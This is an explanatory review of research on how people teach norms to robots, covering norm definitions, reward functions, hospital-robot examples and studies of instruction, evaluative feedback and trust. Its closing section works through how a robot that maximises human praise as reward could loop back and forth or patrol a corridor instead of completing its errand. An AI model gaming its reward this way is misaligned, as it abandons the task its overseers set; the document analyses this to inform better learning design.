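# How people teach norms to robots: instruction, evaluative feedback and learned reward functions

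## Norms, teaching and reward functions: the basic ideas

Norm teaching for robots, a research field between social psychology and machine learning, studies how people can get the robots working around them, in hospitals or schools for instance, to behave acceptably as well as effectively. Norms are the informal rules of a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples ranging from the ban on theft to how close one may stand to someone during a conversation.

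A person who wants a robot to follow such rules can tell it what to do or judge what it did. A program must be able to plan with these instructions or judgements, so they are usually turned into a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which the robot plans to maximise over time. Much of the research that combines the study of how people teach with the mathematics of robot learning comes from Brown University, where the psychologists Bertram Malle and Vivienne Bihe Chi have worked with Eric Rosen and Eric Hsiung on learning algorithms.

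The running example is a robot that assists the nurses on a hospital ward. At the front desk, the supervising nurse asks it to take Ms. Jones her medication. The quickest route goes through an isolation room that the robot may not enter. The corridor is a longer route, and some of the patients along it are asleep. The errand comes from *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020). The forbidden room is based on the off-limits squares in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), where a simulated robot crosses a board of coloured squares.

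### What counts as a norm

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do something, or to refrain from it, that holds in a particular community and a particular context. Two conditions go with it. Enough members of the community must demand of each other that they follow the instruction, and enough of them must actually follow it. In symbols:

N = ⟨S, C, A, Dᶠ, P⟩

S is the community, here the staff and patients of one ward. The hospital across town may do things differently.

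C is the context, and whether an action is acceptable often depends on it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* gives the example of hitting someone, which is fine in a boxing match but not in daily life. On the ward, some contexts sit inside others. The robot should be quiet in a patient's room, but it should answer if the patient asks a question and announce itself if it has come to deliver medication. A robot with only the first of these norms would enter silently and startle Ms. Jones.

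A is the action: knocking, speaking, entering. D is the deontic operator ("deontic" means having to do with duty), and its superscript f is the deontic force, or how strongly people demand the action or its omission. Force runs from −1 for what is strictly forbidden, through 0 for what is merely permitted, to +1 for what is strictly required. One might put entering the isolation room at −1, parking in the middle of the corridor at −0.4 and announcing oneself at +0.7. English has ready-made words for the steps. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, report that people largely agree on how to order such terms, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". (That earlier paper ran the scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for the optional. The later scale is easier to read, since the sign gives the kind of norm and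 the size gives its strength.)

P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually complies. Prevalence and deontic force usually rise and fall together, but they can differ. While a norm is dying out, people may keep demanding compliance even as fewer of them comply. Nearly everyone can also comply with a norm that nobody insists on much, simply because they benefit from it.

The 2019 paper leaves sanctions out of the tuple that defines a norm because one can imagine a community that has never needed them to uphold a particular norm, which would still be a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes norms as typically showing up in regular behaviour that social sanctions keep in place, and that seems right for most norms. Leaving sanctions out of the definition is convenient for a robot, because it can then hold a norm without any record of someone being punished for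 breaking it.

A norm with positive force is a prescription, and one with negative force is a prohibition. A prescription such as "announce yourself" gives the robot something to do, whereas a prohibition such as "do not enter the isolation room" removes one option and leaves open where to go instead. A single prescription can be enough to make the robot act. There is no end to the things it must not do on a ward, but no number of prohibitions would get the medication to Ms. Jones.

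Deontic force also separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and expect it of everyone else. The same test separates norms from goals. Getting the medication to Ms. Jones is the robot's goal on this errand, but the ward as a whole does not require its members to bring her tablets. This distinction is less sharp than it looks, since Malle and colleagues propose treating "be efficient" as a norm, a mild prescription with a force of about 0.3. Values differ from norms because they are ideals that many different actions can serve. The robot might respect a patient's dignity by knocking, lowering its voice or leaving the room, and a norm specifies one of these for one context.

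### Why robots need teachers

The designers could try to write all the norms down in advance. The trouble is the number of contexts. Entering a patient's room when the patient is alone, when a doctor is present and when a visitor is present are three variants of one situation, with norms that partly overlap and partly don't, and every further detail splits them again. (When the Brown group asked people to name the norms for various everyday scenes, most of the prescriptions they named belonged to a single scene.)

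The other shortcut is to let the robot watch people. This works up to a point for prescriptions, since people who follow them visibly do something, but people who obey a prohibition mostly give the robot nothing to observe. If nobody enters the isolation room all week, the robot can't tell whether entry is prohibited or nobody needed to go in. A robot can also mistake a common behavior for a norm. Malle and colleagues describe a hot day at the beach on which many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, and only the standing in line follows a norm. Queueing is more uniform than eating, and people do it although they would rather be served at once. But to use these clues, a robot must work out what people would have preferred to do. Norms also differ by role, so a robot that saw nurses walk in and out of the isolation room might conclude that it was allowed in too.

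The remaining option is to learn from people's spontaneous reactions, but people rarely praise someone for following an ordinary norm such as standing in line. Disapproval is more informative, but it comes only after somebody has broken a rule, and a robot shouldn't learn the rules by breaking them in a ward full of patients. These limits are the case for teaching robots norms deliberately, preferably in addition to some norms that the designers have built in. This is an argument against relying on lists alone or observation alone. It does not establish that people are good at teaching norms, which is a separate empirical question.

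### Four ways to teach

Suppose the robot has reached Ms. Jones's closed door.

The nurse can say "Knock." That is an instruction: it names the action the robot should take in the present situation.

The nurse can instead give evaluative feedback, a judgement on an action the robot has taken or proposed. If the robot rolls straight in, or signals that it is about to, the nurse says "No, that's bad" or presses a button that sends a score of −1. In their survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) list the forms of feedback that researchers have used: a number between −1 and 1, a choice between "correct" and "wrong", a word of praise such as "Bravo!", and a ranking of whole attempts.

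The nurse can also teach by description, saying what is good or bad in general and leaving the robot to work out what to do about it. Examples are "Waking patients is very bad" and "Rooms with a red sign are off limits."

Finally, the nurse can teach by demonstration. The nurse makes the delivery in person, going around by the corridor, knocking and giving a name at the door, while the robot records the sequence of actions to copy or interpret.

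*When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) treats instruction and evaluation as the two primary strategies people use to teach each other, and most of the Brown work concerns that pair. The clearest treatment of description is *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), which uses the example of mushroom picking. A guide can tell a novice which mushroom to take from the patch in front of them, or that blue mushrooms are bad, with a value of −2. The instruction settles the choice in that patch, while the description is of some use in every patch with a blue mushroom, including ones the guide will never see.

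The wider literature uses terms inconsistently. "Advice" has covered instructions, constraints, preferences, criticism and even demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani distinguish first by whether the teacher performs the task (demonstration) or not (advice), and then by whether the advice concerns what the robot will do next (guidance) or what it has just done (feedback). Two common kinds of remark don't fit the four terms above well. "You should have knocked" is corrective feedback. It names an action, as an instruction does, but for a moment that has passed, and it also implies a criticism. "When you bring medication, announce yourself" names an action for every future occasion of a certain kind. The survey classes this as a general instruction, and it has roughly the form of a written norm.

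### From situations to numbers

To plan, the robot needs a model of its task. The standard one is the Markov decision process. The robot is always in some situation and picks an action, which leads with certain probabilities to a next situation. Each step also comes with a number. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present situation and action, not on how the robot got there. The process is written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of states (situations), A is the set of actions, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. S and A mean different things in the norm tuple.

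The reward function, R(s,a), can depend on features of a state instead of on each state separately. Hsiung and colleagues use a board with 50 squares but only five colours. Reward depends on colour, so their robot has five numbers to learn, and what it learns about one forbidden square applies to all the others of that colour. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* also treats a whole set of context-specific norms as a reward function. It is disputed whether a reward function can fully capture a norm.

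γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, two steps away γ² times, and so on. Researchers call a robot with a low γ myopic and one with a high γ forward-looking.

The policy π(a|s) is the robot's rule for choosing: the probability that it takes action a in state s. Given a policy, every action has a value,

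Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Q(s,a) is thus the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the action leads. V(s), the worth of a state, is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a).

The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the robot would currently do in that state on average. It is positive when the action is better than that average and negative when it is worse.

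It remains to get from values back to choices. A robot could always take the action with the highest Q-value. Many learning algorithms use the softmax policy instead:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b),

with the sum over all actions b available in s. Better actions get higher probabilities, but no action gets zero. The attraction is smoothness. A small change in the reward function makes a small change in behaviour, so a program can work backwards from a teacher's correction to the rewards that need changing.

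### The short route and the long one

In a made-up example, reaching Ms. Jones is worth +10, entering the isolation room is worth −3, and every other move is worth 0. The short route takes two moves, into the isolation room and then into Ms. Jones's room. The route through the corridor takes four. The robot does not turn back once it has set off, so only its first choice, at the desk, matters.

The short route gives a reward of −3 immediately and +10 one step later, so its Q-value is −3 + 10γ. The corridor gives no reward for the first three moves and +10 on the fourth, so its Q-value is 10γ³.

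With γ = 0.9, the isolation room is worth −3 + 9 = 6 and the corridor is worth 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, so the robot does better to obey the norm. With γ = 0.5 and the same norm and penalty of 3, the isolation room is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and the corridor is worth 10 × 0.125 = 1.25, so the robot does better to break the norm.

| Discount factor | Q, isolation room | Q, corridor | Softmax probability of corridor | Advantage, isolation room | Advantage, corridor |
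|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.00 | 7.29 | 0.78 | −1.01 | +0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.32 | +0.24 | −0.51 |

With these rewards, the robot prefers the forbidden room only when γ lies between roughly 0.34 and 0.79. An extremely short-sighted robot with γ = 0.1 also obeys the rule, because the isolation room is worth −2 and the corridor 0.01, though it has hardly any reason to set out. A penalty above about 3.85 would make the corridor the better route at every discount factor. A designer would want to know this threshold, but a nurse pressing a −1 button has no way of knowing it.

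Under a softmax policy, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order. In the softmax column, even the forward-looking robot, for which the corridor is plainly better, goes through the isolation room about one time in five. Multiplying all the rewards by ten reduces that to a few times in a million, although the ranking of the two routes does not change.

Advantage depends on how the robot usually behaves. If the forward-looking robot improved until it took the corridor 99 times in 100, the advantage of the corridor would shrink from 0.28 to about 0.01, because the robot's average result would be almost as good as the result of taking the corridor.

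The four kinds of teaching give the robot different information. An instruction fixes part of the policy, such as "at the desk, take the corridor". A description gives part of the reward function, such as the −3. A demonstration shows a series of choices from which the robot must guess the rewards, and many guesses will fit, since a nurse who takes the corridor would do so whether the penalty were 4 or 400. Evaluative feedback is harder to interpret. When the robot with γ = 0.9 turns towards the isolation room, that move has an immediate reward of −3, a Q-value of +6 because the medication does arrive, and an advantage of −1.01. A teacher's score might refer to any of these, and a robot that mistakes one for another could take criticism as mild approval.

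## How people choose between instructing and evaluating a robot

Most systems that learn from a human teacher accept only one kind of teaching, which the designer chooses. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), for instance, children teach a social robot in real time through evaluative feedback. Researchers can learn a lot from such a system about how people teach and robots learn with this feedback, but not whether the teacher would rather have told the robot what to do.

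Chi and Malle have studied what teachers do when they can either instruct a robot or evaluate its actions. They addressed the question in *Instruct or Evaluate* (2022) and reported an experiment on it in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023). If people switch between the two methods for good reasons, a robot that accepts only one misses part of what its teacher is trying to convey. The switching itself may also be informative, and some learning algorithms treat it as evidence.

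### A choice between two methods

In the experiment, each participant teaches a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Throughout the training, they repeatedly choose whether to instruct the robot or evaluate an action it proposes.

At Ms. Jones's door, the nurse could either tell the robot to knock or give a low rating to its proposal to roll straight in. Because the robot has only proposed the action, the nurse can reject it before the robot wakes anyone, and the robot can learn from disapproval without first breaking a rule.

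Chi and Malle found that 89.5% of the teachers used both methods, but a single exception is enough to count as using both. Suppose a session has 15 trials, as in the same researchers' work on trust, and on each trial a teacher has a 90% chance of instructing and a 10% chance of evaluating. The probability that this teacher uses both methods at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. So the result rules out most people sticking rigidly to one method, but many could still strongly prefer one.

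People switched between instruction and evaluation depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's most recent action and the evidence of its progress so far. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, from the Brown group, describes the pattern slightly differently in its abstract, as depending on how expert the robot seems and how well it is learning. Both summaries come from the same research programme and may draw on overlapping data, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

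*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) cites Chi and Malle's finding that teachers instructed the robot less often as it made fewer inappropriate responses. Chi and Malle's abstract also lists task difficulty as an influence but doesn't give its direction, and either direction is plausible. Teachers might instruct more on hard tasks because the robot is more likely to get them wrong. But they might evaluate more if the tasks are also hard for them, since people can often see that a proposal is wrong before they can say what would be right.

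These influences are also difficult to separate. When a robot improves steadily, its recent errors become rarer and its overall record improves as the teacher gets tired. Pressing a button for "good" takes less effort than working out the right action and stating it, so a decline in instruction over the session could come partly from fatigue. Researchers could test this by showing people a robot's successes and failures in a mixed order, so that errors don't become rarer over time.

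### What teachers do after a mistake

Huang and colleagues did this with a robot that was making a salad and had no norms to learn. Its arm was supposed to pick up cups of ingredients and empty them into a mixing bowl. The researchers recorded six videos of about 20 seconds each. In two of them, the arm correctly adds lettuce or tomatoes. In the other four, it tips dishwasher pods into the bowl, pours from an empty cup, fails to close its gripper on the cup of tomatoes, or spills onion over the edge. Every participant watched all six videos, but the order varied between participants, so fatigue should affect successes and failures about equally.

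Thirty-two people, recruited online, chose between two feedback methods for each video. They could press "good" or "bad", or pick an instruction from a list: move forward, backward, left or right, open the gripper, close it, or "none". They also marked the part of the video their feedback applied to. They could give up to five pieces of feedback on a video, but all by the same method.

These participants tended to instruct after errors and to evaluate after successes. The Bayes factor for the difference was about 7,900, meaning the observed choices were that many times more probable if errors matter than if they do not. The exact number is somewhat suspect because the accompanying significance test assumes that observations are independent, although each participant contributed six videos. The direction of the difference is hard to doubt, and it agrees with what Chi and Malle found for a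 robot learning norms.

This pattern has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose the robot has six possible moves and only one is right. If it makes the right move, an instruction would add nothing to "good". If it makes a wrong move, "bad" leaves five candidates, and a robot that tries those in random order will need three more attempts on average to find the right one. An instruction would identify the right move immediately. A teacher who wants to save time should therefore evaluate correct moves and instruct after incorrect ones, which requires no theory of how the robot learns.

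The list of buttons probably exaggerated the effect, though. After a flawless video there was no useful movement to suggest, so a participant who wanted to instruct could only press "none", which meant much the same as "good". In a real conversation, a teacher can still instruct a successful learner by telling it what to do next or how to do the same thing faster.

The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants used the "bad" button more often here than for any other error, although they rated this performance the worst of the six, at 4.3 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). The other errors ranged from 3.8 to 4.0. This suggests that people do not simply instruct more as errors get worse. One participant explained that the robot lacked a concept rather than moving incorrectly, and that a series of movement commands seemed a poor way to teach it one. Others instructed the robot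 by steering its arm towards a cup with food in it.

This case is the closest the salad experiment comes to a norm. "Don't put cleaning products in food" is a prohibition, whereas the six-move calculation assumed a single right answer, as there might be for a prescription. When the teacher means that one thing is forbidden and anything else is fine, "bad" comes close to expressing that, and naming a particular alternative would convey more than the teacher means. Similarly, a nurse who sees the robot turn towards the isolation room might say "no" because any other corridor would do. It would be useful to know whether people generally evaluate to teach prohibitions and instruct to teach prescriptions. The pods are only suggestive evidence, because they appear in a single video that doesn't separate the severity of the error from its type.

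Thirty further participants had no buttons. They typed whatever they wanted the robot to know, and nearly all the effects became weaker.

| After an error, does the teacher... | With buttons | With free text |
|---|---|---|
| mark a narrower stretch of the video? | Yes, strong evidence | Yes, weak evidence |
| give richer feedback? | Yes, instructs more often | Yes, writes more words |
| spend longer on it? | Yes | No difference found |
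| do more of this when the error seems worse? | Yes, on all three measures | Weak evidence, for number of words only |

The second row uses two different measures of "richness". With buttons, Huang and colleagues defined it as the number of options a method offers, which is two for evaluation and seven for instruction, so "richer feedback after errors" just means "more instruction after errors". With free text, they counted words, although a long remark can contain very little information about what to do.

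Many of the typed remarks did contain little information, often just a report of the error, such as that the robot had missed the bowl and spilled the onions. Such a remark is not an instruction, because it names no action, and it implies criticism without giving a score. A human apprentice would have no trouble with it, but a robot would have to work out what had caused the spill and what to change. A few participants encouraged the robot when it failed to pick up the tomatoes, and one told it that it would succeed next time. A program that rated text by how friendly it sounded would record this encouragement as praise for the failure.

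The division between instructing after errors and evaluating after successes is thus partly a result of giving people only two options. Huang and colleagues also point out that their robot never reacted to the participants, who were commenting on recordings. The experiment can therefore isolate the effect of an error, but it can't capture the effect of watching a learner improve over a longer period, as Chi and Malle's paradigm does.

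### Does trust influence the choice?

In their conference poster on how people choose teaching strategies, Chi and Malle name the teacher's emerging trust as an influence, along with the robot's recent performance and overall progress. Trust plausibly matters because a nurse who trusts the robot might let it propose something and judge the result, while a nurse who doesn't might tell it what to do from the start.

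Low trust can go together with instruction even when trust does not affect the choice, because trust depends on things that could affect the choice directly, such as the robot's errors. In a made-up session, the robot gets 80% of the early trials wrong and 10% of the late ones. Its teachers instruct after 70% of errors and 20% of successes, regardless of how much they trust it. They will then instruct in 60% of early trials (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 25% of late ones (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). If their trust climbs from 3 to 8 out of 10 because the robot is doing better, low trust will go together with instruction over the session as a whole.

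A statistical model can adjust for the robot's performance, but it can't fully remove the problem, because teachers who have seen the same performance and trust the robot to different degrees presumably differ in other ways too, such as patience or experience with machines. To show that trust itself affects teachers' choices, an experimenter would have to change it while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. The experimenter could tell half of the teachers that the robot had passed its tests at another hospital, show everyone the same sequence of proposals, and compare how often the two groups instruct.

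Varying how fast the robot learns would change both its performance and people's trust in it, so this alone could not separate their effects. It would still help separate the effect of the robot's progress from that of time. *RoboTeach* (Kassem, Gietl and colleagues, 2025) studies how a student robot's starting proficiency and learning rate affect the people who teach it, but these teachers demonstrate where to place objects and don't choose between instruction and evaluation.

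Chi and Malle's experiments treat trust as an outcome. In *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023), they tracked how 220 participants' trust changed over 15 trials of teaching a robot. Researchers can use this design to relate trust to what the robot has just done, but not to determine whether trust would have developed differently if the participants had only watched.

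That question required a comparison group, so Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people to be either interactive teachers or supervisors. The setting was again healthcare, and the learner was a virtual robot whose performance the experimenters controlled. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Participants reported their trust in the robot during the trials and how much of its improvement they attributed to their own training.

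The teachers' trust fell less than the supervisors' when the robot made its early mistakes. The teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more credit for its progress. These differences held even when the robot learned slowly. Because participants were randomly assigned to teach or supervise, the role itself must have made the difference, so people trust a robot more because they taught it. This makes the poster's association between trust and teaching method harder to interpret, since the method could affect trust as easily as trust could affect the choice of method. Whether trust influences that choice is still an open question.

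The teachers took credit for the robot's improvement, but the experimenters had arranged for it to improve, and the teachers had contributed little, or perhaps nothing. Their mistake is understandable, because they had corrected the robot and it had got better. A teacher's sense of having taught a robot something is therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned it.

The same goes for the teachers' extra trust. Teachers and supervisors saw robots improve under the same experimental control but formed different expectations about further tasks, so they can't both have been right about how far to trust the robot. The supervisors may have been too harsh, since people may write off a machine after a few early errors, and in that case teaching corrected a bias. The teachers may have been too generous, or they may have expected to be there to correct the robot on those further tasks. The experiment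 can't distinguish between these possibilities without a measure of how well the robot would actually do.

The practical advice for a hospital would be much the same in each case. The nurse who trained the robot should not be the only person who decides whether it is ready to work nights alone.

There is also a benefit to consider, because early mistakes are a normal part of learning and a teacher who loses trust after three of them will stop teaching. On this point it matters what role most people will have. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect that as robots become more common, people will mostly supervise them and correct their mistakes instead of teaching them directly. If such supervisors react like those in Chi and Malle's experiment, a robot that starts badly will lose their goodwill faster than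 it would lose a teacher's. (The parallel isn't exact. Someone who corrects a robot's mistakes is already doing some teaching.)

Taking part in the teaching does not protect trust indefinitely, either. In a separate experiment, 60 people each taught a real mobile robot to recognise objects, in person and over five sessions. The robot ran one of three learning programs. When it forgot objects it had learned earlier, people's trust in it fell significantly from session to session, as did their ratings of its competence and usability, but they did not find the teaching more of a burden. Chi and Malle's virtual robot improves and stays better, but it is trained in a single session of 15 trials, which cannot show whether a robot forgets between sessions. If a robot learns to knock and then forgets a few days later, its teacher has to decide whether to repeat the lesson or give up on it.

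When a robot's learning curve is scripted, every participant in a condition sees the same robot, so the experimenter can attribute differences to the role. But participants' teaching has no effect on what the robot learns, so it can't be good or bad. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* favours robots that actually update their behaviour, because this better resembles a genuine learning process. An experimenter studying trust can reasonably do without real learning, but its absence is a serious gap in a study of whether people choose their teaching methods well, because a bad choice has no consequences.

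### How well do untrained people teach?

The evidence so far is about whether people choose systematically, but a systematic choice can still be a poor one. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) asked how close ordinary people come to a theoretically optimal teacher. In their experiments, people taught a robot a concept through supervised learning, giving it examples and saying whether each one fit the concept.

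To see what an optimal teacher would do, suppose the rule is that the robot should announce itself when it is carrying medication and the patient is awake. The robot tracks six yes-or-no features of each situation: whether it is carrying medication, whether the patient is awake, whether a doctor is present, whether a visitor is present, whether it is night and whether the door is closed. This gives 64 possible situations. The robot considers only rules that require certain features to have certain values and ignore the rest. Each feature can be required to be present, required to be absent, or irrelevant, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules.

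A well-informed teacher needs four examples to single out the right rule. The first two show situations in which the robot should announce itself. Both involve medication and a patient who is awake, but they differ on the other four features, which rules those features out. Four rules remain: medication and wakefulness both matter, only one of them matters (two rules), or neither does. The teacher then shows two situations in which the robot should stay silent, one with medication and a sleeping patient, and one with no medication and a patient who is awake. This leaves only the rule that the robot should announce itself when there is medication and the patient is awake.

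A less deliberate teacher might go through an ordinary morning's rounds and point out each time the robot should announce itself. The door may always be closed and it is never night, so the robot can't tell whether the door or the time of day matters. Without an example of when to stay silent, it also can't exclude the rule "always announce yourself", however many of these occasions the teacher points out.

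Cakmak and Thomaz found that people given no advice about teaching were suboptimal in several ways. In a second experiment, they tried to get people to use the optimal strategy. People taught much faster with it, although some parts came more naturally than others. This is rather encouraging, since briefing teachers takes less work than developing a better learning algorithm. But "optimal" in these experiments refers to which examples a teacher shows, so the results don't show that people choose badly between instructing and evaluating. By the reasoning above about six possible moves, their habit of instructing after errors is quite sensible.

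Choosing how to teach a robot is difficult partly because the best method depends on how the robot learns, which the teacher can't see. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, studied this problem by having 150 online participants teach a virtual robot to solve a number puzzle on a 3×3 grid. In every round, participants stated what they intended to teach. After every fifth round, the robot filled in the grid as well as it could to show what it had learned. One group of 50 also received a score for how far the robot's learning had diverged from the teacher's intention. Another group was told only whether any teaching had taken place in the latest round, and the last group received no additional feedback.

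The researchers hypothesized that teaching is more effective when feedback takes the teacher's intention into account. The design addresses a gap in the experiments on method choice, where the experimenter sees which button the teacher pressed but has to guess why. On the ward, a nurse who marks the robot's entry as bad might mean "knock first", "not this room" or "not now". Having nurses state their intention each time would be odd in normal ward work, but in a study it would let a researcher check whether the robot had drawn the right conclusion.

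### Teaching without a menu

All the experiments on choice so far offered participants two methods, except for the group that typed in Huang and colleagues' study. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 online participants what they would do, without listing any options. The participants watched robots learn and could not intervene.

One robot, a cleaner on an 8×8 grid of tiles, had to visit two patches of dirt and leave by the exit without hitting the vases. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. Both learned by trial and error, and the videos showed them at regular intervals in their training. The researchers split each video into early, middle and late parts, and after each part they asked the participants what they would do to improve the robot's learning. The 34 participants each answered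 six times, giving 204 answers.

Hilpert and colleagues sorted the teaching in these answers into five kinds of signal. People wanted to give evaluative feedback, such as a positive signal when the robot turned towards the dirt. They offered corrective advice, for example that the arm should slow down. They described demonstrations and wanted to give the robot information, such as a map of the furniture. Some chose to let the robot continue without intervening.

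Both of Chi and Malle's methods, instruction and evaluation, appear in the answers. Instruction takes more than one form, since "slow down" adjusts what the robot is already doing, while an account of how to sweep the whole floor is a plan for many steps. Giving the robot a map or a goal resembles description, which fits neither of the two standard methods. Holding back is the hardest of the five for a program to handle, because a robot that receives no signal can't tell whether its teacher is satisfied, has given up, or wants to see what it does next. The answers include all three attitudes.

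Many participants wanted to do more than give signals. Some wanted to change the robot, by giving it a sensor for large objects or a better gripper. Others wanted to change the task, and one of them proposed having fewer vases. Hilpert and colleagues compare people who give signals to coaches, those who would modify the robot to engineers, and those who would modify the task to designers. They found that the same teacher may move between these roles. They suggest that people coach a robot until it seems to have reached the limit of its abilities, then turn to more drastic measures. They cite a parallel in earlier research, where people tended to give evaluative feedback early in an interaction and demonstrations later.

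Hilpert and colleagues describe teachers who start with lighter help and increase it. This seems to conflict with the decline in instruction that Huang and colleagues report from Chi and Malle's work, where teachers start with more explicit help and reduce it. Both patterns would make sense if teachers respond to whether the robot is improving. Chi and Malle's teachers watched a robot get better and could help less, while someone whose robot keeps bumping into vases has reason to try something stronger. If so, teachers should give more and more instruction to a robot that never improves, and an experimenter could test this by keeping the robot's performance flat throughout the session.

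The answers also help explain why Chi and Malle found that both the robot's latest action and its accumulated progress matter. Hilpert and colleagues observed that people distinguish a single mistake from a recurring pattern. People also distinguish how well the robot meets the standards of the task from how well it does compared with its own earlier attempts. A robot can fail to reach the box but get closer than it did before, and an observer may respond to either fact.

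Hilpert and colleagues had people watch without intervening because, they argue, teachers in live experiments adjust their feedback to make up for the flaws of the particular robot in front of them, and this "reactive mask" hides their natural approach to teaching. The argument works for studying how people think about teaching, but it is less convincing for designing a robot, since a nurse on the ward will also be reacting to a particular robot's flaws, and the robot will receive that adjusted feedback.

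The help was also hypothetical. The question asked how people would help "if you could", which invites answers such as giving the robot better sensors, and these take only a few seconds to type. The sample was small, and one researcher did the primary coding, although colleagues reviewed it critically and 26 people checked the resulting framework in a workshop. Hilpert and colleagues call their results exploratory. The tasks were also mostly about getting something done. Avoiding the vases came closest to a norm, and neither robot had to deal with disagreement within a community or a rule that applied in one room but not the next.

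Still, the engineers and designers among the participants had a point that applies to norms. A nurse can lock the door to the isolation room instead of repeatedly telling the robot to keep out and giving it negative feedback when it tries to enter.

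## What praise and criticism tell the learner

When the robot turns from the desk towards the corridor, the nurse presses a button that sends +1. To learn from this, the robot has to match the number to one of four quantities in its calculations.

When a nurse gives a delivery robot +1 for a turn at the desk, the +1 could be a reward, which the robot should collect as often as it can. It could be the nurse's estimate of the turn's long-run value, including the delivery at the end of the corridor. It could be an advantage, meaning that the turn was better than what the robot usually does at the desk. Or the nurse might only mean that the turn was right, in which case +5 would have meant the same.

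### A robot that never arrives

Treating praise and criticism as reward is the simplest approach to build, because a designer can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. But this approach causes problems when a task takes more than one step.

Suppose Ms. Jones's door is two steps down the corridor. The nurse gives +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back, and the feedback stops when the robot arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the door collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back collects 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on each round trip, and every round trip counts 0.81 times as much as the one before. If it does this forever, it collects

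(1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9.

So a robot that maximises reward never delivers the medication, although every signal from the nurse had the right sign.

The nurse could remove the incentive by penalising the step back more heavily. The penalty would have to exceed 0.71 at this discount factor, or 0.97 at a discount factor of 0.99. A real ward also has many more places where the robot could walk in circles.

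In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a condition under which added rewards can't create such loops. The designer gives every situation a fixed number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ must be

F(s,s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the robot approaches the door and then retreats, it loses what it gained. Suppose the potential is −2 at the desk, −1 halfway and 0 at the door. The first step forward now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the second earns 1, and stepping back to the desk loses 0.8. Going straight to the door is worth 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.0, and looping forever is worth the same, (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.19 = 2.0.

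The robot no longer has a reason to loop, but the bonuses don't give it a reason to go to the door either. Bonuses of this form cancel out of every comparison, so the robot needs some other reward for arriving, such as +10 for the delivery. The bonuses can speed up learning once somebody has written that reward down, but they don't help when the robot has only the nurse's praise to learn its task from.

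### Do people reward loops?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether real teachers leave such loops open. They asked 39 people online to train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and keeping out of a garden. Each dog made one move, and together the 24 moves covered every possible step on the grid. People responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to "a few delicious treats", which the researchers coded from −1 to +1.

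The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step circuit that goes up the path and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Participants also thought that dogs take future rewards into account. When asked, 92% said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Given these responses and beliefs, a dog that wanted treats should have kept repeating the circuit.

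Only one person's feedback followed the pattern that suits a reward-maximising dog. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the fourth reading predicts. Another 17 judged the type of tile the dog was on, and praised it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

People in this last group treated "keep out of the garden" as a rule separate from the errand, and their praise meant something like "that's allowed". They gave positive scores to actions that were merely permitted. A nurse who says "good" whenever the robot stays out of the isolation room would be doing the same, and a reward-maximising robot could respond by patrolling the corridor all day to collect the praise.

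In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, walked the path perfectly on days six and seven, and took the circuit on day eight. Total feedback for the circuit was still positive for 24 of the 37 people, with an average of +0.67. People gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, but the rewards never reached zero.

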